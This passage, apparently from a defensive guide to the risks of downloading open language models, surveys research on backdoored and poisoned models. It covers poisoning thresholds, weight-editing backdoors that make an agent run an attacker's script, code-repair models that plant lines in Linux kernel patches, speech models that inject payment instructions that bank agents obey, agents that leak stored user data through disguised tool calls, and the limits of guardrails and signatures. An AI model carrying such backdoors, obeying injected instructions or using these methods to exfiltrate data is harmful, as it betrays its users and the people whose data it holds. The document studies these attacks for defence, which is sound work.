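The lowest count comes from a July 2026 demonstration by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. According to Digital Trends, she needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make an open model reliably write code that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. She also found larger models easier to compromise. Ten examples would have failed on Lelle's smaller filter but worked 85% of the time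 on the larger one, so her number is believable. But Digital Trends doesn't report an attack success rate or what condition, if any, triggered the insecure code. A model that always writes insecure code is also dangerous, but ordinary testing could expose it.

These results don't establish a number of poisoned examples below which a model is safe. Even if they did, a user couldn't count the poisoned examples used to train a downloaded model. A large clean dataset in the model's description doesn't rule out a few dozen poisoned examples.

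### Poisoned data and malicious releasers

These counts matter most when the releaser is honest and the attacker can only slip examples into the training data. Every extra example raises the chance of being noticed, and the attacker gets one try. In one setting, with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean conversations, Pallakonda and colleagues trained the same agent with four random seeds, and attack success ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The training loss was almost the same each time, so an honest releaser watching it would have had no warning. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the practical side of poisoning fine-tuning data less than that of poisoning web text.

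A malicious releaser does not face these difficulties. If 25 examples are too few, the releaser can use a commercial language model to write 3,000. If one run fails, the releaser can train again and publish the version that works. A user who worries about the releaser can therefore conclude from the thresholds only that the attack takes little effort.

The releaser can also edit the weights directly, without using poisoned examples. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) reports an early version of this method, in which changing 1.1% of a model's weights planted false medical facts while the model's performance on other biomedical tasks held up. The researchers tested the method on 1,025 false facts. These edits have no separate trigger phrase. The model gives the false answer when someone asks about that fact, so a doctor who happened to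 ask and knew the right answer would catch it.

More recently, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, did something similar to an agent in an attack he calls Lazarus. According to TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code*, the agent was a model with 8 billion weights that carries out tasks through a command line. He changed ten of its neurons, the small units of calculation inside the network, choosing ones that are almost idle in normal use. The agent worked on a web server as asked for three turns. When the server then returned a "connection refused" error, which was the trigger, the agent downloaded and ran an outside script. Anthropic's Claude apparently worked out much of the method when Papailiopoulos asked it whether a backdoor was possible without retraining. This is a single example with no reported success rate. Still, even a truthful account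 of clean training data cannot rule out a backdoor, because the releaser could have edited the weights afterwards.

### Evidence from particular fields

The clearest demonstration involves code repair. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada fine-tuned five open models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with 8 to 117 billion weights, to repair security bugs. When the code belongs to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, the models repair the bug but also add one unneeded line. In this demonstration, the line only prints a harmless message. The trigger is the project the code comes from, so a tester has no secret word to search for.

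Mada used 2,500 training examples for most of the runs, and 802 of them carried the extra line. Many of the clean examples placed the same bugs in other projects, including other operating systems, which taught the models to react only to Linux. In tests, the line appeared in all 613 kernel repairs and in none of the other 328, and the repair itself was correct every time. Most of the kernel tests used files that were not in the training data. The computing cost about $30, and the quickest of the five models took 14 minutes to train.

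A reviewer who checks only whether the bug is fixed would approve these patches, but one who reads every line would question a stray print statement. A real attacker would need a subtler change that fits the surrounding code each time, which is presumably harder to teach a model. The models may also have recognised the kernel largely from the file path, since Mada reports no test with the path hidden. Mada works for AISLE, which sells protection against such attacks, so an independent replication would be useful.

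*SilentCall* and the kernel experiment use at least a few hundred training examples, but simpler coding payloads need fewer. The blog post *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a model that inserts a malicious script whenever it writes a web page, and an email filter that passes any message from the author's domain, however malicious. A reliable backdoor took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one GPU. The email filter is also relevant to finance because the post presents it as a fraud detector. It is easier to exploit than Lelle's filter because the trigger is the sender's address.

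Krčo and colleagues studied an attack on speech models that comes closer to causing financial loss. The attacker picks a particular person, such as a chief executive, and trains the model on recordings of that person's voice. Two minutes of real recordings were enough when combined with 18 minutes from a voice-cloning program. In the simplest version, the poisoned model replaces whatever the person says with a fixed phrase. This worked on 90% of new recordings of the person with Whisper-medium and 97% with a model from Nvidia. Other people's recordings wrongly triggered the backdoor 1.7% and 0% of the time, respectively. The attacker needs no access to the victim's microphone or messages, because the victim's own voice triggers the backdoor.

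In another version, the model ends the transcript with an added instruction to transfer $5,000. It did so in 97% of the target's transcripts. The researchers then passed the transcripts to agents built on GPT-4o and several Claude models in a simulated bank, and in the worst case an agent made the transfer 87.5% of the time. These models, from well-known laboratories and now some generations old, had no backdoor, but they followed an instruction that seemed to come from their user. A user who checks only the main model can therefore still be attacked through a downloaded transcription model.

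Krčo and colleagues also trained a payload that reverses the meaning of what the target says by adding or removing "not". In a medical dictation program, such a payload could change "she is allergic to penicillin" to "she is not allergic to penicillin" for one doctor and nobody else. This is more worrying than a planted false fact because a colleague who reads the note later has no way to tell that it is wrong.

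*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) covers both prompts written to mislead a medical model and fine-tuning that alters the model itself. Only the fine-tuning attack is a reason to distrust a download, since a misleading prompt could work just as well on a model no one has tampered with.

For law, the nearest evidence is Lelle's filter. Like a model that marks contract clauses as acceptable or risky, it reads text written by an outsider and returns a short label. The other side in a negotiation could put a trigger phrase into a clause, and a backdoored model would mark the clause as acceptable. It is unclear whether 25 examples would be enough to train in a backdoor that works on long contracts, because Lelle tested only one task, with short prompts.

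### Larger models, harder payloads and other triggers

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 13 billion weights, which a small organisation can run on its own hardware, so the range fits the clinic well enough. Larger models seem to be at greater risk. Lelle and Paxton-Fear both found the larger models easier to poison, and Souly and colleagues cite earlier work by Bowen and colleagues that reached the same conclusion. Mada's largest model has 117 billion weights but uses only about 5 billion of them for each token, so it is weaker evidence about very large models than its size suggests.

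A more serious limit is that the conversations used to test SilentCall came from the same generator as its training conversations, and real users are messier. The attack success rate might well be lower in an office, although an attacker stealing passwords needs only one success. The payloads are also simple. Lelle's is one word, Mada's is one line and SilentCall's is one command, the same every time. Krčo and colleagues found that ordinary poisoned training could teach a fixed phrase, but they needed an extra stage of training to reliably teach a payload that depends on what the person says. A backdoor that writes a different, well-hidden flaw into every program would presumably be harder to install than these results imply.

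The researchers also chose their own triggers. This matters more for detecting the backdoor than for judging how bad an attack can be, because a real attacker would also choose a trigger and would drop one that worked badly. A test that finds an RFC citation may do so because its designer knew to try RFC citations.

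## Privacy risks: the user's data and the data inside the model

A user who only runs a downloaded model puts the data it reads at risk, such as the records in the clinic's database, but running the model doesn't change its weights. Fine-tuning it further also puts the user's own examples into the weights, and somebody may later extract them. The releaser's training data may also contain personal details about people the user has never met, which the model can repeat even without a backdoor.

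### Data the user adds by fine-tuning the download further

A company might download a finance model, train it further on a few thousand questions from its own customers and put the resulting chatbot on its website. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that the releaser of the original model can then recover many of those questions. The releaser only needs to send messages to the chatbot and doesn't need access to the new weights.

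The attack depends on a common way of computing the training loss. A fine-tuning example consists of a question x and the answer y that the model should learn to give. If the training program computes the loss over the whole text, the loss for one example is

−log P(x) − log P(y | x)

The first term teaches the model to write the question, which a chatbot never has to do, and the second teaches it to answer. Because of the first term, the model starts to memorise the questions over several training passes. Outsiders can't easily extract them, because the model has learned to produce such questions in the user's part of a conversation and chat software has it write only the assistant's part.

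The attacker can get around this with a backdoor. Before publishing the model, the attacker trains it on ordinary questions and answers mixed with some special examples. In each special example, a secret instruction asks for a training question that begins with a given word, and the target answer is an exact copy of one. The model learns to respond to the instruction with whatever it predicts a user would write, not only with the questions in those examples. When the company's fine-tuning changes these predictions, the response to the secret instruction changes too.

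Zhang and colleagues checked this explanation by comparing the model's predictions for the word after "Please" in the user's part with its predictions after the secret instruction. They measured the difference as KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.61 without the backdoor and 0.11 with it.

The researchers tested the attack on four base models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 32 billion weights. Acting as the releaser, they first used one public dataset to train the backdoor into each model. Then, acting as the user, they fine-tuned each model for five passes over 5,000 examples from another dataset, which contained either general questions or many questions about finance. At most 0.28% of the user's questions also appeared in the releaser's data, so that overlap can't explain the results.

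In the more realistic test, the attacker doesn't know how the company's questions begin. The attacker tries the most common opening words from public datasets and collects 2,000 replies for each word the model seems to recognise. This attack recovered at most 76.3% of the 5,000 questions word for word. The higher figure, 94.9%, comes from the largest model under ideal conditions, where the attacker knows every opening word and how many questions begin with it.

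Both figures required many replies. Fifty opening words, which were enough to recover more than half the questions in many of the tests, would take up to 100,000 replies. The ideal test used 200 replies for every question in the dataset, or about a million in total. A company that limits how much each visitor can ask, or reads its logs, would have a fair chance of noticing the attack. But even 15,000 replies from a backdoored model with 7 billion weights revealed 39.6% of the general questions. For the same model without the backdoor, the paper reports 5.0% in one table and 9.1% in another, so further fine-tuning carries some risk even when the download is harmless.

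Benchmarks would not have revealed the backdoor. The backdoored 7-billion-parameter model matched the clean one on a standard test of general knowledge, with both scoring 71.3%, and did slightly better on a test of following instructions.

The attacker gets the questions in the training examples but not the answers, and the questions are often more sensitive. In examples for summarising clinical notes, the question includes the note itself. The researchers did not test the attack on clinical notes, but they found that most wrong replies go wrong near the beginning, which suggests that length alone does not protect a note.

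The attacker also has to find the company's chatbot. Many developers name the model they started from. In case they don't, the releaser can train in a second backdoor that makes the model give a fixed reply to a code word. After the user's fine-tuning, two models with this backdoor gave that reply 99% and 81% of the time, while models without it never did.

### Precautions when fine-tuning a download

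Several obvious precautions failed. Increasing the number of passes over the user's data from one to ten generally improved the attacker's results, because the model memorised the questions better. Training a LoRA adapter instead of the full weights made little difference, as did quantising the finished model to 8 bits. When the researchers added 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests, one of two models refused about 12% of the attacker's requests, up from 2%, but the attacker could repeat the requests it refused.

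A user could also ask the fine-tuned model for its training questions and check whether it reproduces suspiciously many. This worked when the releaser's secret instruction was in plain English, where a differently worded request recovered 26.7% of the questions, compared with 4.6% from a clean model. But when the releaser had trained with a nonsense phrase, the user's request recovered only 6.2%, while the releaser's recovered 35.9%. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

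To compare the remaining defences, Zhang and colleagues scored how closely each reply r matched a training question x. With p as the stretch of text that the two share from the first word onwards, the score is

2|p| / (|x| + |r|)

An exact copy scores 100%. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example has much influence, cut the average score from 50.9% to about 1%. But the model's accuracy on a set of maths problems also fell, from 14.0% to 4.6% at the weakest privacy setting and lower still at the stronger ones.

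A much easier precaution is to compute the loss on the answers only, which removes the term −log P(x). The model still receives each question as input but no longer learns to generate it. The researchers tried this with a backdoored 7-billion-parameter model and the general questions.

| Model and training | Average match | Best match in ten replies |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, loss on questions and answers | 29.8% | 63.5% |
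| Clean, loss on questions and answers | 13.4% | 27.4% |
| Backdoored, loss on answers only | 5.2% | 14.3% |

When the loss was computed only on the answers, the backdoored model leaked less than a clean model trained on the full text. The paper uses this result to show what the attack needs, but it is also the most useful result for users. It comes from a single model and dataset, and the attacker had not adapted to the precaution. Answer-only loss also does not protect personal details in the answers, which the model still learns to write. A summary of a patient's note is an answer, so names and other identifying details should be removed from both the prompts and the answers before training.

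Whether users get answer-only loss by default depends on their training software and its version. Zhang and colleagues used an early-2025 version of TRL, Hugging Face's training library, which by default computed the loss on all the text. In the current version, the default depends on the data format, according to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*. LLaMA-Factory's *Arguments*, the settings page of another popular training program, lists answer-only loss as the default.

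| Program and data format | Default loss covers | To train on answers only |
|---|---|---|
| TRL, separate "prompt" and "completion" fields | Answers | Keep the default |
| TRL, conversations stored as "messages" | The whole conversation | Set `assistant_only_loss=True` |
| TRL, plain text | All the text | Convert to separate fields |
| LLaMA-Factory | Answers | Leave `train_on_prompt` off |

The "messages" format is easy to get wrong because it is a natural way to store chat logs. The setting that fixes the problem needs the chat template to mark where each answer begins and ends. The chat template is the small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. TRL adds these marks itself for well-known model families. For other models, the user has to check the template, which normally comes from the releaser.

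A contributor to the Hugging Face forum thread *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True* prefers separate prompt and completion fields because they mark where the answer starts. The contributor warns that a training run can finish without errors even if it computed the loss on the wrong text. TRL labels tokens excluded from the loss −100, so a user can print the tokens with other labels for a few examples and check whether they include any part of a question.

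### Earlier privacy backdoors

Researchers had built privacy backdoors before, but these needed more access or revealed less. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, edited a model's weights by hand to create "data traps". A trap is a unit in the network that computes

h = max(0, w·x + b)

where x is the input and w and b are weights the attacker has chosen so that very few inputs make h positive. When one does, the training step changes w by −ηgx and b by −ηg, where η is the step size and g measures how strongly h affects the loss. Dividing the first change by the second gives x, the training example itself. If g is large and positive, the same step also pushes the unit so far down that no later input activates it, and x stays in the weights until training ends.

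An attacker who releases a backdoored model can recover a user's fine-tuning data by comparing the final weights with the original ones. Feng and Tramèr recovered near-perfect copies of questions from a BERT model that a user had fine-tuned to sort questions into categories. The attacker needs the final weights, and would have them if the user published the fine-tuned model. The attack also reduced the model's accuracy, and the researchers tested it only on classifiers in which the user had trained all the weights.

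An attacker limited to queries could reconstruct training examples only from small networks, but could still carry out membership inference, which means finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. This can be harmful by itself. If all of a model's training notes came from an HIV clinic, anyone who finds out that a person's note was among them learns something about that person's health.

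In *Privacy Backdoors* (the two papers share a main title), Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) made membership inference much more accurate for language models. Their attacker already has some records and trains the model to memorise them before releasing it. Fine-tuning then strengthens the model's memory of any of these records that are in the user's data and weakens its memory of the rest. The attacker infers which records the user's data contains from the probability the fine-tuned model assigns to each one.

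In one test, the researchers fine-tuned a medical version of BERT on hospital notes mixed with invented patient records. The attacker correctly identified 2.4% of the training records without the backdoor and 93.3% with it, at a false positive rate of 1% (the share of records outside the training data that the attacker wrongly flagged).

LoRA helped more against this attack than against the one by Zhang and colleagues. In a test on a small general model, it cut the share of correctly identified records from 87.4% to 32.6%. Training the adapter on a 4-bit copy of the model cut that share to 4.9%. The main tests used models with a few hundred million weights or fewer, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the models people download today.

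| Attack | Access to the fine-tuned model | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and Tramèr, main attack | The weights | Whole training examples |
| Feng and Tramèr, query version | Queries, with the model's scores | Whether a known record was in the data |
| Wen and colleagues | Queries, with the model's probabilities | Whether a known record was in the data |
| Zhang and colleagues | Queries, with text replies only | Whole training questions |

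Keeping the weights private and hiding the model's probabilities would stop or weaken the older attacks, but not the newer one, which needs only the text that any public chatbot returns.

### Data the model meets in use

A user who never fine-tunes the downloaded model avoids all of these attacks, but a backdoored agent can still steal the data it reads. SilentCall sends stolen data out through a tool call, and so do the agents that Zhang and Pei built for carers and other groups, which disguise the call as a search.

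The agent has one tool that looks up stored information about the user, such as name, location, contact details and past conversations, and another that searches the web. When a question contains the trigger, the agent reads the stored information, encodes it as a string of characters, and puts it in the web address of a request to the attacker's server, which is disguised as a source of documentation. The agent can run a genuine search at the same time.

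The researchers trained the backdoor into three open models with 7, 12 and 20 billion weights, using 2,500 examples for each trigger. Each test used 1,000 triggered questions and invented user data. In each test, the agent read the stored data and contacted the attacker's server after between 94.3% and 98.8% of the questions. For single-word medical triggers, the range was 94.5% to 96.4%. On a general test of conversation, the backdoored models scored less than 1% below the originals.

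The attacker can also use the server's reply to draw out more information. A direct request for the user's location would look odd in a search result, so the researchers trained a second model to write factual sentences that hint at the missing detail. In one example, the reply includes the fact that network performance varies by internet provider and region, which prompts the agent to ask the user about both.

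Zhang and Pei tested whether two common guardrail programs, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, would remove the attacker's replies. Both ran after a ranking step that keeps only the five most relevant search results. The table gives the share of replies that reached the agent.

| Content of the attacker's reply | Ranking only | With NeMo Guardrails | With LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant information only | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
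| Information and an open request for details | 66.1% | 40.3% | 27.1% |
| Information and a hidden hint | 88.6% | 86.7% | 81.2% |

The guardrails stopped many of the open requests but few of the hints. More importantly, they examined only the text the search returned, and by then the agent had already sent the stored data. The experiment shows that a user who installs one of these programs to filter search results has no protection against the first theft, but it doesn't show how well a guardrail would do if it inspected outgoing requests.

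It is uncertain how much more the attacker would get from a longer conversation. The paper estimates that the attacker would collect about 7.8 of ten personal details after five turns with a fully cooperative user, and 2.6 if each turn had only an even chance of keeping the attack going. These estimates were calculated, not measured, and the 7.8 looks too high because the formula printed with them gives at most about 6.5.

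### Personal data in the releaser's training set

An honest releaser can also cause a privacy problem by training on real records without removing personal details. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on clinical data reproduced protected health information (the American legal term for medical details linked to an identifiable person) and other sensitive details that the term does not cover. Some of the memorised text was harmless, such as standard disclaimers.

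Larger models memorised more, and so did models that went through the data more times. Memorisation could rise while the model was still improving on text it hadn't seen, when a releaser would want to keep training, so stopping early doesn't reliably prevent it. Further fine-tuning doesn't reliably erase the old data either. Models first trained on a large body of medical text still remembered a substantial part of it after fine-tuning for a specific task.

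The same thing could happen with contracts or customer-service logs, because memorisation does not depend on the subject. Logs may be riskier than most data, since a regular customer's name and address can appear in many of them.

Extracting such data can take very little skill. *On the Privacy of LLMs* describes a test of GPT-J-6B, an older general model whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers gave it a blank email header 5,000 times, and its replies contained an average of 374 different addresses that appear in those emails. The paper also explains that such tests are hard to interpret because a model completing the phrase "please send an email to" almost always writes something that looks like an address, whether or not the address exists. The researchers could check the addresses against the training data, but someone who has only downloaded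 a model usually can't.

A user who sees a plausible name and diagnosis in a model's output can't easily tell whether the person is real. The releaser is more likely to know, so the user should ask whether the training data contained real records and how the releaser removed names and other identifying details. A vague answer is a good reason not to put the model online, because whoever does so may be disclosing real records to anyone who queries it.

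### The clinic's exposure

For the clinic, the most serious risk is to the data the model reads in use, because an attack like Zhang and Pei's could send that data out through the drug lookup unless the clinic limits the model's network access. The clinic's own notes enter the weights only if it later pays the supplier to fine-tune the model on them. In that case, it should ask for answer-only loss, have identifying details removed from the notes and summaries, and let only staff query the fine-tuned model. The releaser's training data is mainly a risk to other people's patients. A doctor who asks about one patient could get details from a stranger's note, which would breach the stranger's privacy and could endanger the patient being treated if the doctor thought the details were about that patient.

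## Choosing a model and checking its source

Every attack described so far depends on somebody who trained the model, altered it or supplied its data. A user who downloads an official base model from the laboratory's own account has to trust far fewer such people. Users should therefore check whether a base model can do the job before looking for a fine-tune.

### How much a fine-tune adds

In medicine, a recent general model often does as well as a specialised one. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 medical fine-tunes, all with fewer than 10 billion weights, with their general base models. On eight sets of mostly exam-style questions, 12 of the 13 beat their base model, but none matched Qwen3-8B, a newer general model. Qwen3-8B averaged 66.0%, compared with 61.3% for the best fine-tune.

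Fine-tuning helped less consistently with hospital records. Ren and colleagues used 1,000 hospital admissions to test whether models could choose a missing medication or a suitable procedure from eight options. Qwen3-8B scored 43.6% and the best fine-tune 43.3%, while three fine-tunes did worse than their base models. The researchers suspect that training data taken from exams or written by other models doesn't resemble real records closely enough. GPT-5, which users cannot download, scored 64.1%. A clinic that keeps its data in-house therefore loses far more accuracy by using a small model than by doing without a fine-tune.

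The same fine-tune can look good in one test and bad in another. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested UltraMedical, a medical fine-tune of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on 87 tasks based on real clinical text in nine languages. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) tested it on medical vocabulary.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|
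| Exam-style questions (Ren and colleagues) | 51.5% | 57.9% |
| Decisions from hospital records (Ren and colleagues) | 28.5% | 40.9% |
| Clinical text, score out of 100 (Wu and colleagues) | 29.0 | 20.2 |
| Choosing a term's definition (Keng and Sun) | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Recognising specialist terms (Keng and Sun) | 58.8% | 53.1% |

The gap on definitions is small enough to be due to chance. On the last test, UltraMedical labelled too many ordinary words as specialist terms. It was also overconfident in both of Keng and Sun's tests, which is a serious fault in a clinic because staff are more likely to believe a confident answer.

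These comparisons don't show that fine-tuning is useless. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* also found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, but it notes that the models differed in age and scale as well as specialisation. A fine-tune keeps the limits of its base model, and newer general models overtake it. Qwen3 dates from 2025, so the medical fine-tunes in these tests have probably fallen further behind since.

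Fine-tuning a more recent base model can still help. *Tug of Watts* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's average score on a group of medical tests from 74.7% to 81.0%. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) compared Google's MedGemma 4B with Gemma 3 4B, the general model it is based on, using 1,273 questions from American medical licensing exams. MedGemma got 53.3% right and Gemma 46.4%. But when Ren and colleagues used a five-option version of the same exam, MedGemma scored 59.7% and a general Qwen3 model of the same size scored 73.6%.

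(Buskila ran MedGemma from a quantised copy that a member of the public had uploaded. Nothing suggests that anything was wrong with it, but even a careful study of an official model can end up relying on a stranger's file.)

The pattern is similar in law and finance. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested models on Chinese court cases, where two older legal fine-tunes scored 0.37 and 0.45 and an unmodified Qwen3-8B scored 0.64. The paper's own fine-tune of Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 and beat every other model in the test, including Gemini 3 Pro. But it was trained with 2.7 million examples on statutory law, which a law office could not collect. *LegalOne* (2026) likewise found that a new legal model with 8 billion weights performed about as well as much larger general models.

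*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) planted errors in Chinese financial documents and scored models from 0 to 100 on finding them. The financial fine-tunes Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1 scored 3.2 and 15.8, while Qwen3-8B scored 40.0. Training Qwen3-14B on this exact task raised its score from 43.2 to 53.9, but the same process generated the training and test errors, which favours the fine-tune. In *BizFinBench.v2* (2026), the best financial model got 35.7% right, less than a general Qwen3 model of the same size.

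### Alternatives to a stranger's fine-tune

The easiest way to improve results is to put a few worked examples in the prompt. Wu and colleagues gave each of 95 models five randomly chosen examples, and 91 did better than without them. DeepSeek-R1, a large general model, rose from 44.2 to 51.4. By comparison, when neither model was given examples, the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma scored only 0.9 points higher than its base model, a difference that could be due to chance.

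Another option is document retrieval, in which software searches a trusted collection, such as the clinic's own guidelines, and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. The evidence is mixed. Buskila found no significant gain for either 4-billion-parameter model, but the collection consisted of answer explanations from another medical exam. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) used textbooks and a more elaborate search, and found a significant gain on questions from the same licensing exam. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) gave general models passages from the official curriculum of a finance qualification, which helped overall, though overly narrow searches sometimes made the answers worse. The benefit seems to depend heavily on the quality of the documents and the search, and a user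 can improve both without trusting a releaser.

The clinic's doctors could write 300 typical questions, set a passing score, and test a current official base model with examples and guidelines in the prompt. If it passes, the clinic doesn't need the fine-tune. If it fails, the clinic can test a fine-tune on the same questions, using a machine with no patient data. If the two models disagreed about as often as Buskila's did, the margin of error for the difference in their scores would be about six percentage points either way, so a lead of two or three points would be a poor reason to accept a stranger's model.

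If the base model falls short, the next choice is a fine-tune from an accountable publisher, meaning a named organisation that users can contact and that would lose customers or face legal action if its model stole data. MedGemma is one such fine-tune. A complete product from such a supplier may also be worth considering, though the evidence conflicts. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), American physicians rated a specialised clinical tool above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, but an earlier study found general tools better on several measures.

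Training one's own fine-tune makes most sense for a narrow task with many existing correct examples. Assigning diagnosis codes is one such task, because a hospital's old records contain the codes. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) found that small medical models fine-tuned for this task could outperform the best general model it tested.

| Choice | What the user needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
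| Official base model with examples or documents | Good examples and a trusted collection | A backdoor in the base model itself |
| Fine-tune from an accountable publisher | Proof that the publisher really released it | Poisoned training data; a stolen account |
| Own fine-tune | Many correct examples and someone who can train a model | Poisoned public data; mistakes in training |
| Stranger's fine-tune | Every check available, and strict limits on access | All of the above, and a deliberate backdoor |

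### The publisher's name and the fake privacy filter

A user who still wants to download a fine-tune should begin with the publisher's own website and follow its link to the hub. A link from the hub page to the publisher's website doesn't prove that the publisher released the model, because anyone can link to a famous company.

On 7 May 2026, for example, HiddenLayer found malicious code in a Hugging Face repository that impersonated an OpenAI model, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI had released the real model, Privacy Filter, in April at "openai/privacy-filter". It finds and removes personal details in text. The impostor, at "Open-OSS/privacy-filter", had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a program supplied with the model. On Windows, the program installed malware that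 stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

The fake reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the model, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns typical of automatic generation, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. Nobody knows how many of the downloads were by real people. A place on the trending list is therefore no evidence that a model is safe, and it makes the model more attractive to an attacker who wants victims quickly.

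Comparing the model's name with the link on OpenAI's site would have exposed this fake, but that check doesn't always work. HiddenLayer found nearly identical malware in six models from another account, with names that suggested quantised, merged or "uncensored" versions of well-known models. Users expect strangers to publish such versions, so there is often no official link to check against.

### The account's history and the model's description

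The next thing to check is the account's age and earlier uploads. A new account gives the user little evidence about the releaser, but it isn't suspicious in itself, since every honest releaser starts with one. Useful signs are earlier models that independent people have used and discussed, and a real name or organisation that exists outside the hub. Likes and followers are weak evidence, because some of the accounts that appeared to promote the fake privacy filter also followed the account with the six other models.

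An account's good history may also have been built by someone other than the person now using it. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, warn that attackers can use leaked access tokens, which work like passwords, to publish from a respected account. Attackers can also register names that respected organisations have abandoned, as Saraf and Balassiano later did in their experiment. If an old account suddenly starts publishing a different kind of model, it is worth asking the organisation about it through its own website.

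The model's description should name the exact base model and its version, the training data, and the person or group that did the training. The user can use the base model's name to find out how old it is and, later, to compare the weights. If the releaser won't name it, the user should choose another model. Few releasers disclose full details of their training data, so requiring them would rule out most models on the hub. That requirement is reasonable for a model that will read patient records, but less so for one that sorts public news articles.

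### Fixed versions and hashes

A releaser can replace the files behind a model's name at any time. On Hugging Face, each version of a model has its own identifier, and the user can tell the download software to fetch only the version with a chosen identifier. This keeps the user from unknowingly downloading a later update. It also protects against an attacker who takes over an abandoned name, because the attacker's files would have a different identifier and the download would fail.

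The user should also record the hash of every file, since any change, even to a single weight, produces a different hash. Comparing the hashes again before loading the model is worthwhile because attackers in a November 2026 campaign altered models after users had downloaded them.

A matching hash shows only that two files are the same. If the expected hash comes from the page that offers the download, an impostor can post the hash of the malicious file there, and the hashes will match. The check is useful if the expected hash comes from the publisher's own website or from a copy that the user has already checked.

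### What a signature proves

A digital signature connects the hashes to an identity. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, the publisher's software computes a hash H for every file and lists the results in a manifest:

M = {(name₁, H(file₁)), (name₂, H(file₂)), …}

The signing software signs M, the list of file hashes, with a secret key. The user's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with M, and checks the signature with the matching public key. Anyone who alters a file must also change M to match, but cannot sign the new version without the secret key.

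The user still has to know whose signature to expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* introduces a free signing tool that has users enter the publisher's claimed identity and the login service that confirms it. The Open-OSS account could have signed its fake model as Open-OSS, and a user who copied that identity from the fake page would have received a valid result.

A valid signature proves who signed the files and that they are unchanged, but not that the model is harmless. Signing helps only against tampering that happens after the publisher signs, although Red Hat's page lists model and dataset poisoning among the attacks it helps prevent. If a releaser trains a backdoor into a model and then signs it, the model will still pass the signature check. NIST's advice to treat models as untrusted components therefore applies to signed models too.

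### How far signing has spread

Tools for checking a model's signature exist, but they work only if the releaser signed the model, and most fine-tunes on Hugging Face are still unsigned. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presented a common signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF says it has also built signing into Kaggle, Google's hub.

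These steps are useful, but mostly to people who download from large companies, since few other publishers sign their models. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) still lists further standardisation among its future directions. Users will probably find no signature on a small releaser's fine-tune, and a missing signature is weak evidence of the releaser's intentions.

Hubs also scan files, but they don't always block downloads of the ones they flag. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes an adapter on Hugging Face whose files contained code that collected sensitive data and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged it as unsafe, yet anyone could still download it. Microsoft offers malware scanning for "high-visibility models" in its own catalogue, which are unlikely to include an obscure fine-tune. Neither company's scan checks the weights for backdoors.

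### How common malicious models are

The best-known count of malicious models on Hugging Face is from 2024. Zhao and colleagues built a scanner called MalHug and ran it for more than three months on a copy of the site at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700. Hugging Face has more than quadrupled in size since then, so the rate may have changed.

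The figure of one in 7,700 is a share of uploads, but a user's risk also depends on which models they download. Half of all models have hardly any users, while the fake privacy filter spent part of a day at the top of the trending list. Someone who picks models from that list faces a different risk from someone who downloads only from laboratories' own accounts.

A low base rate also affects how much a detector's warning means. Let π be the share of models that are malicious, s the share of malicious models that the detector catches, and f its false positive rate, here the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags. The probability that a flagged model is really malicious is

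πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Checking a model's source first makes later tests easier to interpret. Suppose a detector catches every malicious model and has a false positive rate of 1%. If one model in 7,700 is malicious, only about 1.3% of the detector's warnings are correct. But if the user has already noticed a copied description and a week-old account, the probability that the model is malicious might be higher before the test. At an illustrative one in 20, the same warning would be correct 84% of the time.

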